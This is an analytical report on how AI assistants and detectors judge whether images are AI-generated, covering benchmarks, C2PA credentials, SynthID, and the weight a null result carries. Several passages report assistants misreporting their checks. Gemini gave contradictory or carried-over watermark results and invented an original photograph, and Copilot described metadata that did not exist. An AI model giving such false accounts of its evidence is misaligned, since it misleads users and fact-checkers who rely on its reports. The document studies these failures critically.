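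The corrected answers show that a search can find a good article, not that the models became better at judging pictures. Search may help explain why chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia when NPR and NewsGuard asked about them (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). A story that is spreading has words to search for and may already have a rebuttal. A new picture often has neither, so an assistant should usually be less confident about it in the first few hours.

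### What OpenAI and Google objected to

Google said that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, unlike most users. This criticism is fair for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which appear in 11 and 10 of the first 33 cases. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, from what was then Google's newest generation, appears in seven. Grok appears in 23 and ChatGPT in nine. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so these counts aren't error rates.

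Google also retested the claims on the Gemini website and said it "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were already online. The trial had shown that answers often improved once a fact-check was published, so the retest can't show how the website would have answered a day before publication.

OpenAI objected that tests through its developer interface (API) don't reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience. The API and the app can have different instructions and tools, so the trial can't measure the app's error rate. But at least some of the tested models could search the web, since they cited Full Fact's articles.

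OpenAI's second objection is stronger. Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, so a model may have read the post without seeing the picture. This seems to have happened with an AI-generated image of a political rally in Wigan. Given a link to it, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the image as the back of a bus, and ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well these models judge the images and videos themselves. But if a model couldn't open the picture, it should have said so instead of describing it. People also send links, so these errors matter even if uploading the file would have prevented them.

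### Documents that look official

Sometimes the claim is written in the image itself, as in a fake notice postponing an exam. *SynCred-Bench* contains 600 AI-generated images of this kind, including receipts, chats and news pages, and 450 real images. On average, fifteen models identified 31.2% of the fakes and called 17.1% of the real images AI-generated. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 69.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4% of the real images, while GPT-5.4 identified 11.5% and wrongly flagged 2.4%. When GPT-5.4 calls an image real, the odds that it is authentic therefore rise by a factor of only about 1.1, compared with about 3 for Opus.

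The models' stated confidence did little to separate fakes from real images. When a model labelled too many real images "AI", the researchers raised the confidence needed for that verdict until the model mislabelled no more than 5% of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash's detection rate then fell from 46.5% to 1.5%, and GPT-4o's from 20.7% to zero.

The models often treated an official appearance as evidence that the document was real. When they missed a fake, 66% of their explanations cited its structured layout or template, and 61% cited features typical of a screenshot or app. But the image generator had been told to imitate a layout, and it could also imitate signs of copying. The leading closed models caught 11 percentage points fewer fakes when a document looked like a photograph of a screen than when it looked like a clean original. Blur and distortion in such a picture could come from photographing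 the screen rather than from faking the document.

Twenty students also struggled with these images, catching 60% of the fakes but calling 36% of the real images AI-generated. The commercial detector Hive did best, catching 75% of the fakes and mislabeling only 0.9% of the real images, although *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) found that detectors generally do much worse on documents than on natural photographs. *SynCred-Bench* measures only whether AI made an image, so a photograph of a real printed notice would count as real even if the notice contained a lie.

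### Receipts that do not add up

An assistant can check the arithmetic on a receipt without a web search. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT4o-Receipt*, used OpenAI models to write and draw 935 receipts and added 300 real ones. Many of the AI receipts seemed to have wrong totals, which the researchers attribute to the image generator drawing digits as shapes without calculating anything. For example, a receipt with a subtotal of $24.99 can look normal until someone adds up the items and gets $24.74.

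| Observer | AI receipts caught | Real receipts called AI | AI receipts reported to have wrong sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 63.2% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 10.4% |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% | Not asked |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best models beat people because they can do the arithmetic. But the prompt told the models to check the sums. People only rated how realistic each receipt looked, typically spending 14 seconds on it, and weren't asked whether it was fake. The researchers counted a rating of 3 or less out of 5 as "AI". People with a calculator and the same instructions as the models might have done much better.

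A wrong sum is weaker evidence that a receipt is fake if real receipts often appear to have one too, and the study doesn't report how often they do. Discounts or a misread digit could make a genuine receipt seem wrong. The models also disagreed, with Llama finding no arithmetic errors in 89% of the AI receipts, compared with only 2.6% for Claude. Nobody independently checked all the sums, so it isn't clear how many of the reported errors were real.

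If only one receipt in a hundred were AI-generated, even the best results would be mostly false alarms. About 12% of Claude's "AI" verdicts would be right, and about 26% of Gemini's. A claim that a receipt's total is wrong is still more useful than a remark about natural textures, because the user can check it by adding up the prices.

Wrong sums are stronger evidence that a receipt is fake than correct sums are that it is real, since a forger can fix the sums. Zhang and colleagues expect wrong sums to become less useful for spotting fakes as image generators improve. Forgers can also start with a genuine receipt and change only a few figures. *AIForge-Doc* (2026) tested this with 4,061 altered receipts and forms, and GPT-4o did about as well as chance. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a later test with more than 3,000 documents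 altered by GPT-Image-2, in which people were right 50.1% of the time. Scam AI, which publishes the GPT4o-Receipt and AIForge-Doc datasets, builds fraud detectors, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such forgeries are hard to spot.

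## What content credentials and watermarks can establish

A forged receipt with correct sums may still carry a content credential or watermark from the tool that made it. Neither depends on a visible flaw, so both can work on pictures that look perfect. But the tool has to add the signal, and the signal has to survive until someone checks for it.

### How a content credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, publishes the open standard for content credentials. Suppose a phone that supports the standard photographs a flooded street. An explainer by C2PA (2025) describes the parts of the record, which the camera software puts together roughly as follows:

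1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time and the action "created".
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and adds it as another assertion. Any change to the picture would produce a different hash.
3. It ties the assertions together in a claim and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It attaches a certificate identifying the holder of that key. Websites use the same kind of certificate to prove their identity.

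A checker recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then tests the signature and traces the certificate back to an authority on a trust list. It also checks that the certificate was in date and that nobody had revoked it.

If someone later crops the photo in an editor that supports the standard, the editor signs a new record that lists the crop and refers to the earlier version as its "parent". The standard has separate labels for material added to a picture and for inputs such as an AI prompt. A full record can therefore distinguish a generated scene from an edited photograph, which a SynthID watermark can't do. With such a record, Gemini would not have had to guess whether Novak's picture of Trump, Paxton and Grimace began as a real photograph.

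The history can have gaps, though. Someone could strip the record from an AI-generated picture, open the picture in editing software that supports C2PA, and save it with a new record. The signature would be valid, but the history would begin when the picture was opened in that software. C2PA's specification includes a status code for source material of unknown provenance, and an assistant that sees this code should mention the gap. Editing software can also remove some assertions from an earlier record, but it must note the removal and can't remove the list of actions or the hash.

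### Four outcomes and what an assistant can say

OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, lists four possible states for an image's credentials. Each supports a different statement:

| State | What the checker found | What an assistant can say |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | An intact record that matches the file, from a signer on a trust list | "This company's software signed a record that AI generated the picture." |
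| Valid | An intact record that matches the file, from a signer who isn't on a trust list | "The record is unchanged, but I can't confirm who signed it." |
| Invalid | A record that failed at least one check | "There is a record, but I can't rely on it." |
| Not present | No record | "I found no record, which is common for real and AI-generated pictures." |

Anyone can create a certificate with a company's name on it, so the name in a record that is "valid" but not "trusted" may be false. OpenAI's checker still reports a detection for either state if the record lists OpenAI as the issuer and includes an AI-generation action. This may help it recognise older images. But if the checker relied only on the name, someone could sign a real photograph as "OpenAI" and make it look AI-generated. The guide doesn't explain how the checker prevents this.

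An invalid record isn't proof of forgery. A mismatched hash shows that the file changed after signing, but the change could have come from a website compressing the picture. According to Google, Gemini's checks may also reject credentials that a software bug has damaged or that come from products missing from C2PA's list of conforming products. A camera without an internet connection can't get a trusted time-stamp when it signs a photograph. If nobody adds one before the certificate expires, the record becomes invalid, even if the picture hasn't changed.

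Missing credentials are very weak evidence that a picture is fake unless most real photographs have them. If 5% of real photographs reach the checker with credentials and no fakes do, finding none multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A checker can also report credentials as "not present" when they exist, because some apps store them on a remote server, which Gemini doesn't check.

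OpenAI's checker gives "not detected" as its main result both for a picture with no credentials and for one with a trusted record from a camera maker, because neither has a record of AI generation from OpenAI. An assistant also needs to read the fields for the record's state and issuer, or it would miss the good evidence of the second picture's origin.

### What a trusted record leaves open

Even a trusted record doesn't show that the event in the picture happened. C2PA notes that credentials establish only whether the provenance information is well formed, untampered with and from a trusted signer, not whether it is true. A camera can sign an accurate record for a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen displaying an AI-generated image. In the second case, the record would correctly show that a camera took the photograph, but a viewer might conclude that the scene on the screen was real.

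*Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (Ziv, 2026) raises the serious concern that these systems could create false confidence in content marked as genuine. The risk depends on how an assistant words its answer. A file's record can support the statement "a camera recorded this file on 3 May", but "this is real" claims more than the record can support.

The record can sometimes disprove a caption, because a trusted timestamp shows that the file existed by a certain date. If someone presents the flood photo as taken this morning but its timestamp is from last year, the caption is false. A timestamp from today wouldn't prove the caption true, because someone could have signed an old picture today.

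Knowing that AI made a video doesn't establish whether the event it shows happened. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fabricated video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, China. The authorities detained its publisher over the false emergency claim, even though the publisher had labelled the video as AI-generated. The label was accurate, but some viewers could still have taken the video as an illustration of a real collapse.

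### How SynthID differs

SynthID works by making small changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice and a matching detector can recognise.

| | Content credentials | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Usually in the file, as signed data | In the pixels or sound |
| Information | Signer, tools, edits, dates and source files | Mainly that a participating AI tool made or edited at least part of the content |
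| After a screenshot | Gone | Often still readable |
| On a camera photograph | Possible | Only if an AI tool has edited it |
| How to read it | Software that supports the open standard | A matching detector |

OpenAI uses both content credentials and watermarks on supported images. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that credentials give more detail, while the watermark can remain when the credentials are lost. A checker may find one without the other. A sample reply in OpenAI's developer guide shows an image with trusted credentials but no detectable watermark. The missing watermark doesn't invalidate the credentials, and an assistant should report the two results separately.

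Google says SynthID usually survives resizing, recolouring and compression, but that many alterations together may make it unreadable. Very simple pictures may have too little detail to hold a watermark, and a small AI edit may not leave a detectable one. EBU Spotlight (2026), published by the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's detector missed a Google-made image when it was photographed on a screen. Some people also try to remove watermarks. Wu and colleagues cite an attack, MarkNull, that strips them from AI-generated images.

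A positive result can still be very useful. Wu and colleagues describe how Google's detector helped debunk a hoax photograph of a senator in hospital. The watermark established that AI had made or edited the picture, so nobody had to rely on visual clues such as shadows or fingers.

### What finding no signal is worth

Let r be the share of AI-generated images in which a checker finds a signal. If it never finds one in a real image, then

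odds(AI : real) after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − r)

Suppose that half of 100 images are AI-generated, and that the checker finds a signal in 40% of those and in none of the real images. It flags 20 images, and 30 of the remaining 80 are AI-generated. Finding no signal therefore lowers the probability that an image is AI-generated from 50% to 37.5%. If the checker found a signal in 90% of the AI-generated images, only 5 of the remaining 55 would be AI-generated, so the probability would fall to about 9%.

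The table gives the probability that an image is AI-generated after a checker finds nothing:

| Share of AI images before the check | Finds 10% of AI images | Finds 40% | Finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 37.5% | 9% |
| 20% | 18% | 13% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 0.5% |

The bottom row shows why finding no signal can seem more informative than it is. If only 5% of images are AI-generated, an assistant that says "probably real" when it finds no signal will nearly always be right, but it would also be right 95% of the time if it said this about every image without checking.

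If half of all AI images come from tools that the checker covers, and the signal survives in 80% of those images, r is 40%. If a second check also finds nothing, the assistant can't necessarily multiply the odds by (1 − r) again, because both checks will miss an image from a tool that adds no signals.

The average r also overstates how often images made to deceive carry a readable signal. People who make pictures for fun have little reason to avoid a tool that adds watermarks, but a forger can choose one that doesn't or try to remove the signal. If only 10% of deceptive AI images carry a readable signal, finding no signal lowers the probability that an image is AI-generated from 50% to 47%. An assistant should therefore give a null result less weight for a suspicious payment receipt than for a picture of a cat in a spacesuit.

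### How the official checkers word a null result

OpenAI's wording about missing signals is the most careful. When it launched its public checker in May 2026, it said the tool would not draw a definite conclusion if it found no signal. OpenAI's developer guide calls this an "absence of detected evidence", not proof that a person made the content or that OpenAI's tools didn't. The company also lists reasons an image from its own tools might have no signal, including its age, an unsupported product, and damage from cropping or compression.

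Google's help page for Gemini says that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, the picture "wasn’t created or edited by Google AI", but that another company's AI might have made it. The second claim is right, but the first goes too far and contradicts the page's own warnings about repeated alterations and small edits. "I found no sign that Google AI made this" would be accurate.

The website SynthID.com, which Google launched on 7 October 2026, is more accurate. When Novak uploaded a picture made by Grok, the site returned a message that it was "unlikely that this media was made with AI from a SynthID partner". It also displayed a note that the picture might have come from an organisation outside the scheme, or from a partner that hadn't yet adopted SynthID. The message was correct because the site didn't cover Grok's maker.

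The word "unlikely" could still mislead someone who reads quickly. Suppose 100 pictures include 50 real ones, 30 from SynthID partners' AI tools and 20 from other AI tools, and the site finds the watermark in 90% of the partners' pictures. It finds no watermark in the other 73 pictures, which are 50 real ones, 3 from partners and 20 from other AI tools. Only 4% of those 73 came from partners, so "unlikely" is fair, but 32% are AI-generated. Novak expects many people to assume that a picture without a watermark is real.

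What has happened to the file also affects how reasonable "unlikely" is. Google advises people who upload a screenshot to crop it tightly around the image, which removes the surrounding app but keeps the whole picture. A test of Meta's checker showed that cropping out much of the picture itself is different.

### Meta's checker and cropped images

In July 2026, Meta previewed a tool that detects Content Seal, the watermark it puts in every picture from its Muse Image generator. Reuters tested the tool on 40 of these pictures. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, report that it recognised all the originals but missed 55% after Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size. Meta had said on its website that the tool could identify its images even after cropping. It told Reuters that the tool was a preview and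 that heavy cropping might remove the signal.

In these results, a null result is much weaker evidence for a cropped copy than for an original. Suppose a picture is equally likely to be real or from Muse Image. If the tool misses 55% of cropped Muse pictures, a null result lowers the probability that the picture came from Muse from 50% to only 35%. The tool identified all 40 uncropped originals, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%, so a null result on an original lowers the probability to below 7%. The crops were severe and the sample was small, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 70% for the miss rate on cropped pictures. The test also doesn't show how well Google's or OpenAI's watermark would survive the same crops.

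Sarah Barrington, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching only 90% of cases would still be a great improvement on catching none. If an image has a 50% chance of being AI-generated, finding nothing with a check that catches 90% of cases lowers that chance to 9%. This holds only if the 90% rate covers images from every generator, in the condition in which people upload them.

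### When a checker finds a signal in a real picture

The calculations so far assume no false detections, which may not hold. In October, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said this was wrong, and Google updated the tool after the investigation.

The posters' word isn't proof, because someone on a politician's staff could have used an AI editing feature without mentioning it. "Made or edited" also covers both small changes and invented scenes. But the images appeared to be real, so an assistant that said "this photo is fake" based on this result could have done a lot of harm.

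False detections can greatly weaken the evidence from finding a signal, but they hardly affect the evidence from finding none. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and the checker finds a signal in 20 of them. If it also flags 1 in 1,000 real pictures, about 95% of its detections are right. If it flags 1 in 100, that adds about 9.5 false detections, and only 68% of its detections are right. Five examples don't show the actual rate of false detections.

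Someone could also create a misleading detection on purpose. They could take a genuine photograph, make a harmless change with an AI editor that adds a watermark, and circulate the copy as evidence that the event never happened. The detection would be correct, since AI did edit the copy. An assistant should therefore say "AI made or edited at least part of this file" and try to find an earlier copy before judging whether the scene is real.

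### Which tools leave a signal

The main official checkers cover different companies' tools, so the same picture can give different results:

| Checker | Media | What it can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Images, video, audio | SynthID from Google's tools; compatible content credentials from many companies |
| SynthID.com | Images, video | SynthID from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao |
| OpenAI's checker | Images, audio | OpenAI's credentials on images; SynthID from OpenAI's tools |
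| Meta's checker | Images, video, audio | Meta's Content Seal |
| TikTok's checker | Images, video | Credentials and watermarks from ByteDance products, including TikTok and CapCut |

An image made with ChatGPT can therefore carry a SynthID watermark that SynthID.com reads but Gemini doesn't. Gemini might still identify the image from its credentials, but a screenshot would remove those. OpenAI's checker doesn't accept video. EBU Spotlight reports that journalists have tried uploading screenshots from OpenAI-made clips instead, which might give a clue to their origin. Nvidia has a video detector that looks for statistical traces of AI instead of a watermark, so its results belong with those of other pixel-based detectors.

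More companies are becoming SynthID partners. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) listed Apple and the voice company ElevenLabs among Google's partners in July. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) says the detector will work with Apple's models "soon". A company can therefore be a partner before the detector can recognise its pictures.

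PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the number of watermarked files has also grown, from more than 10 billion in May 2025 to over 100 billion images and videos a year later. These figures aren't enough to calculate r, because they don't include the number of AI images without a watermark. The 40% and 90% in the calculations are therefore illustrations, not estimates of current coverage.

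More cameras are adding content credentials too. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) describes credentials for photographs from its Pixel 10 phones and an extension to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. OpenAI says other camera makers and news organisations are adopting the same standard. But existing photographs won't gain a capture record, so many genuine pictures will still lack camera credentials.

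### Legal duties to mark AI content

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Wu and colleagues explain that systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. EBU Spotlight's statement that all AI-generated or modified content has required a label since August is therefore too broad. The accompanying code of practice, which Google has signed, is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding.

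Since 1 September 2025, China's rules have required covered generation and distribution services to use both explicit labels, which people can see, and implicit ones.

If companies comply, these laws should make null results more informative for new pictures. They don't add signals to old pictures, restore signals that screenshots removed, or make every company's signal readable by every checker. Open models are harder to cover because people can run them on their own computers. People can use Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, for example, to generate and edit pictures without going through Alibaba's servers, so the company can't add a mark there.

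## Whether assistants follow provenance evidence

A watermark or content credential helps the person asking about a picture only if the assistant looks for it and passes on the result correctly. An assistant defers properly to provenance evidence if it:

1. runs a check when it has one that covers the file
2. reports the result accurately, including when the check failed to run
3. gives a valid signal more weight than the picture's appearance
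4. treats a null result as weak evidence
5. never describes a check it didn't run

A valid signal should outweigh appearance. Suppose, as an invented example, that one picture in twenty is AI-generated, and a checker finds a watermark in 90% of AI pictures and 0.1% of real ones. Finding a watermark raises the probability that a picture is AI-generated from 5% to about 98%. Now suppose the picture also looks completely natural and the suspected generator is Gemini 3 Pro Image, whose fakes nearly always passed as real in Tan and colleagues' study. The natural look lowers the odds of AI by only 6%, so the probability stays at about 98%. Even if the checker wrongly flagged 1% of real pictures, the natural look would only lower the probability from 83% to 82%.

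Evidence stronger than an image's appearance can still override a watermark. Full Fact found that Google's tool flagged pictures whose uploaders denied using AI. In such a case, the photographer's original file should count for more than the detector's result.

### Which assistants can run a check

Gemini can read SynthID watermarks and content credentials in a chat. In August 2026 the credentials check worked on the Gemini website and in the Android app but not yet on iPhones, so an Android user and an iPhone user could upload the same file and get answers based on different evidence.

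Google also limits use of the checks. Users must sign in, upload one file at a time and keep videos under 90 seconds, and they get about ten image checks in any 24 hours. Users who exceed that limit get a notice, and any verdict on the extra image would have to rest on other evidence.

OpenAI's checker is a separate web page, and developers can also build the checker into their own products. As of July, it was not part of the chatbot (Schenk, 2026, *Warning*). Meta also previewed a separate tool (Yildirim, 2026, *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*).

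Claude, Grok and Copilot don't appear to have a reader either. *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not joined the SynthID scheme by July 2026. In January, Chomnalez and Marchl noted that xAI did not claim Grok could recognise its own output. In October, Novak tested Grok with a picture it had made of Trump, Paxton and Grimace. Grok replied that the picture was "almost certainly" made by an image model and suggested Flux or Midjourney, but not Grok. It correctly identified the picture as AI-generated, and its answer is what one would expect from an assistant judging by eye.

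An assistant's claim to have a tool is poor evidence that it does, since Copilot once described reading metadata that didn't exist. An assistant with no watermark reader can still defer properly by telling the user that it can't check and suggesting SynthID.com or OpenAI's page. SynthID.com requires a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account, which most assistant users will have.

### From upload to answer in Gemini

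Suppose someone attaches a photo in Gemini and asks, "Is this AI-generated?" The answer involves several steps:

1. The language model calls the SynthID detector, or fails to. The user can ask for the check by typing "@synthid" after attaching an image, according to 9to5Google.
2. The detector looks for a watermark. In Schenk's tests, a graphic flashed up briefly while Gemini contacted it.
3. The detector returns a result. For a video, Google says the scan covers the sound and the visuals and the answer specifies which segments contain a watermark. Even then, the watermark may not run through the whole segment.
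4. Where the user's version supports it, Gemini also reads any content credentials.
5. The language model writes the answer, using the results and what Google calls "its own reasoning".

The user sees only the finished answer and perhaps the graphic. A good detector doesn't guarantee a good answer, because the language model can fail to call the detector or misreport its result.

Both seem to have happened in January 2026. The White House's X account had posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes three attempts to find out from Gemini whether the White House version carried a SynthID watermark:

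| Attempt | Did Gemini mention SynthID? | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Google's AI had probably made or changed at least part of the picture |
| Second | No | It was "an authentic photograph" |
| Third | Yes | Google's AI had not made it, but another company's might have |

The second answer was the worst because Gemini didn't mention SynthID, which the reporters had asked for by name, and called a picture real that the White House didn't deny altering. It also described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which fits Noem's version of the picture rather than this one.

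The first and third answers contradict each other. A detector should give the same result for the same file, so at least one answer probably misreported the result. Google couldn't reproduce the first answer, and outsiders had no easy way to read the watermark. The reporters' first upload may have included Noem's version as well. If so, Gemini could have noticed that the faces differed, concluded that someone had edited one of them, and wrongly credited SynthID. That is only a guess, but it shows how an assistant could reach a correct conclusion and still give a false account of its evidence.

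The Intercept had already published a story based on the first answer. It had other good evidence that the picture was altered, including an account from Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene. But the claim that Google's AI had altered it depended on Gemini's report.

The third answer had the best wording of the three for a null result. In it, Gemini warned that "the tool cannot determine if other AI products were used", which users need to know.

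### One file's result for another file

In July 2026 Schenk found a more systematic fault while checking a video for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. He generated a picture and a clip with Gemini, and took a photo and a clip himself. He then opened four Gemini chats, uploaded one real and one AI-generated file in each, and asked about a watermark after each upload. In every chat, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second file.

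A real photo uploaded after an AI picture therefore appeared to have a watermark, and an AI picture uploaded after a real photo appeared to have none. Schenk's colleagues reproduced the fault with other files, and it occurred even when the first file was an image and the second a video. The detector's graphic appeared each time, so even a user who watched for it would have had no warning.

While the fault lasted, Gemini's answer about the second file depended entirely on what the user had uploaded earlier, so it was not evidence about that file. A wrong report about a watermark is also more dangerous than a wrong remark about shadows, because people have good reason to trust watermarks more.

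Google told Schenk on 16 July that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and his own tests appeared to confirm this. Before the fix, he advised people to start a new chat for each file, which is still an easy precaution against mixing them up.

### Google pictures that Google's assistants accepted

An assistant can fail to recognise a picture made by its own company's generator. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, describes a case from the Philippines. People there were looking for Elizaldy Co, a former lawmaker charged in a corruption case over flood-control projects, and a viral picture appeared to show him in Portugal. When they asked Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of its search engine, it told them the picture was authentic, although Google's own generator had made it.

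AFP traced the picture to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's image generator. The picture drew more than a million views, and the developer later added an "AI generated" label to the post. AFP found a similar case in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, where Gemini and Copilot both accepted a Gemini-generated picture of a protest march as real.

These are failures of judgement, but the assistant probably wasn't ignoring a watermark result. Google announced SynthID checking in the Gemini app on 20 November 2025 and said that Search would get it later. AFP's report came out at about the same time, so AI Mode almost certainly couldn't check for the watermark when people asked about Co, even though Google had the technology to recognise its own pictures. Weatherbed, in *Google is trying to make deepfake detection more accessible for everyone*, later reported plans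 to add the checks to Search and Chrome.

AI Mode erred by calling the picture authentic without any evidence of where it came from. AFP chose its two cases because the assistants had failed, so the cases can't show how often this happens.

### One cat, several verdicts

About a week after Google launched the check, CNET's Reed, in *Gemini's AI Image Detector Only Scratches the Surface. That's Not Good Enough*, compared assistants that could read the watermark with ones that couldn't. Reed had Nano Banana Pro make a picture of a black and white cat lying on a Monopoly board, then asked several assistants and models whether it was AI-generated:

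| Assistant or model | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Gemini phone app, using SynthID | AI-generated |
| Gemini 3, from visual analysis | AI-generated |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, from visual analysis | Real |
| ChatGPT, on two different days | Real once, AI-generated once |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Looked real |

A watermark result shouldn't depend on which language model writes the answer, so Gemini 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash would have agreed if both had received the detector's result and followed it. Their disagreement is a sign that they were judging the picture by its appearance. Gemini 3 was right, and the picture contained visible clues, since the board had Park Place in several wrong positions. ChatGPT gave a long explanation both times, so the length of an explanation didn't indicate whether the verdict was right.

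Reed also tried an AI-generated infographic that Google had given to reporters. The phone app identified it from the watermark. The browser version of Gemini, which did not have the check yet, said that the design could have come from AI or a person and that its SynthID tool had found nothing to indicate AI. When Reed asked it to try again, it reported an error with the tool.

A watermark check that fails with an error gives no evidence about a picture's origin, whereas a check that runs and finds no watermark can give strong evidence. Suppose a picture has a 50% chance of coming from Google's AI, and the detector finds the watermark in 95% of such pictures. Finding no watermark lowers that chance to about 5%, while an error leaves it at 50%. An assistant that reports an error as "nothing found" is therefore wrongly presenting it as strong evidence that Google's AI did not make the picture.

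### A correct detection followed by an invented photograph

By October 2026, Gemini could get the detection right and still mislead the user. It correctly flagged the golf course picture with Grimace but also described an original photograph that Novak could not find.

Gemini could have answered that the watermark didn't show whether there was an original. Instead, it invented a history that made the event look real, though the event apparently never happened. The correct first sentence probably made the rest of the answer more believable.

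Content credentials might have settled the question. Google began adding them to Nano Banana Pro pictures from the Gemini app in November 2025, but Novak doesn't mention any, so the file may not have had them, or Gemini may not have used them.

The check also seems to work well when it runs. Gemini recognised all five Google-made images in Chomnalez and Marchl's extra tests, and Reed found that the check worked on a screenshot. Сизов reports that the watermark in the hoax picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in hospital also survived screenshots on several platforms.

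Five correct answers out of five is encouraging, but five images are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. An assistant that missed 45% of such images would still get five in a row right about 5% of the time. Because Google's tools made all five images, the test can't show how Gemini handles real photographs or checks that find nothing. The same assistant usually failed on unmarked Sora videos, which had no Google watermark for it to find. Its accuracy can therefore depend heavily on where a file came from, which is usually what the user is trying to find out.

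### A source label on medical images

The Gemini cases involve a few files each. *Text Over Image* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger, related experiment that tested how far a written statement about a picture's origin can change a model's verdict when the picture stays the same.

The dataset has 1,200 pairs of medical images, each made up of an authentic image and a copy that an AI editor changed to show a different diagnosis. The authentic images are 500 chest X-rays, 500 close-up photographs of skin and 200 children's chest X-rays. Another model rejected edits that looked implausible, and clinicians reviewed the rest.

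Seventeen vision-language models judged whether each image was real or fake. They saw it alone, then with a short record containing patient details and a diagnosis, and then with the same record plus one of three source labels. The table shows how each label changed average accuracy compared with the record alone:

| Source label | Authentic images | AI-edited images |
|---|---|---|
| "Hospital" | Little change | Little change overall |
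| "AI-preprocessed" | Fell, but less than with the label below | Rose somewhat |
| "Edited by Nano Banana (AI Editing Technique)" | Fell by 56 to 66 points | Rose by 59 to 64 points |

The ranges cover the three sets of images. Across all models and sets, the Nano Banana label lowered accuracy on authentic images by an average of 61.1 percentage points. Google's MedGemma-27B, a medical model, accepted 97.6% of the authentic adult X-rays with the plain record and none with the label. Accuracy also fell to nearly zero for the general Gemini models. Larger models were not necessarily more resistant to the label, since accuracy collapsed on all three sets for Qwen3-VL-32B but fell much less for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

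The label made the models answer "fake" about 60 percentage points more often for both authentic and edited images, without making them better at telling the two apart. If half the images were authentic, the accuracy gained on edited images would nearly cancel the accuracy lost on authentic ones, and average accuracy would change by less than 4 points. In the terms used for the portrait tests, the label mainly shifted the models' decision criterion.

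The "Hospital" label had a less obvious effect, because most models caught few of the edited images even without it, so their overall detection rates could not fall far. But of the edited images that a model caught with the plain record, it missed between 46% and 75% with the label, depending on the set. Gemini 3 Flash's detection rate on the children's X-rays fell from 19% to 12%.

### Error or reasonable trust?

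Chiu and colleagues are too quick to treat these changes as a weakness just because the image stayed the same. The prompt told the models to weigh all the available evidence, and a note that someone edited a picture with Nano Banana is direct evidence about whether it is authentic. A radiologist who found such a note in a patient's file would be unwise to ignore it because the X-ray looked normal.

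The label is evidence of editing if it appears more often on edited images than on authentic ones. Suppose 500 of a hospital's 10,000 images are AI-edited, and staff have correctly labelled 300 of those and mistakenly labelled 10 authentic ones. About 97% of the labelled images are then edited, so "fake" is a sensible answer for any of them. In the experiment, every authentic image got the same label as its edited copy, so the label carried no information, but the models had no way of knowing that.

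Provenance evidence is also often the best evidence available. From the image alone, InternVL-3.5-14B detected only 9.6% of the edited skin photographs. Giving weight to a person's statement that an image was edited is therefore reasonable when a model can't detect the edit itself.

But some of the models' behaviour is hard to defend even if the label is honest. "AI-preprocessed" could mean only that software had sharpened a genuine scan or reduced its noise. When given this label, the medical model Lingshu-7B changed from a right answer to a wrong one on 86 of the children's X-rays.

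MedGemma-27B also kept following the Nano Banana label after Chiu and colleagues told it to ignore the source field. Among images where the label had changed the model's answer from right to wrong, the instruction restored the right answer for 17.2% of the adult X-rays, 28.3% of the children's X-rays and 1.8% of the skin photographs.

After giving a final answer based on everything it had, each model gave a second verdict based only on the image, which provides the most useful evidence. When a label changed the final answer on an authentic image, the general-purpose and leading commercial models often kept their visual verdict. In effect, they answered that the image looked real but the label indicated an edit. This is a reasonable way to treat a label, and it lets the user see where the evidence conflicts.

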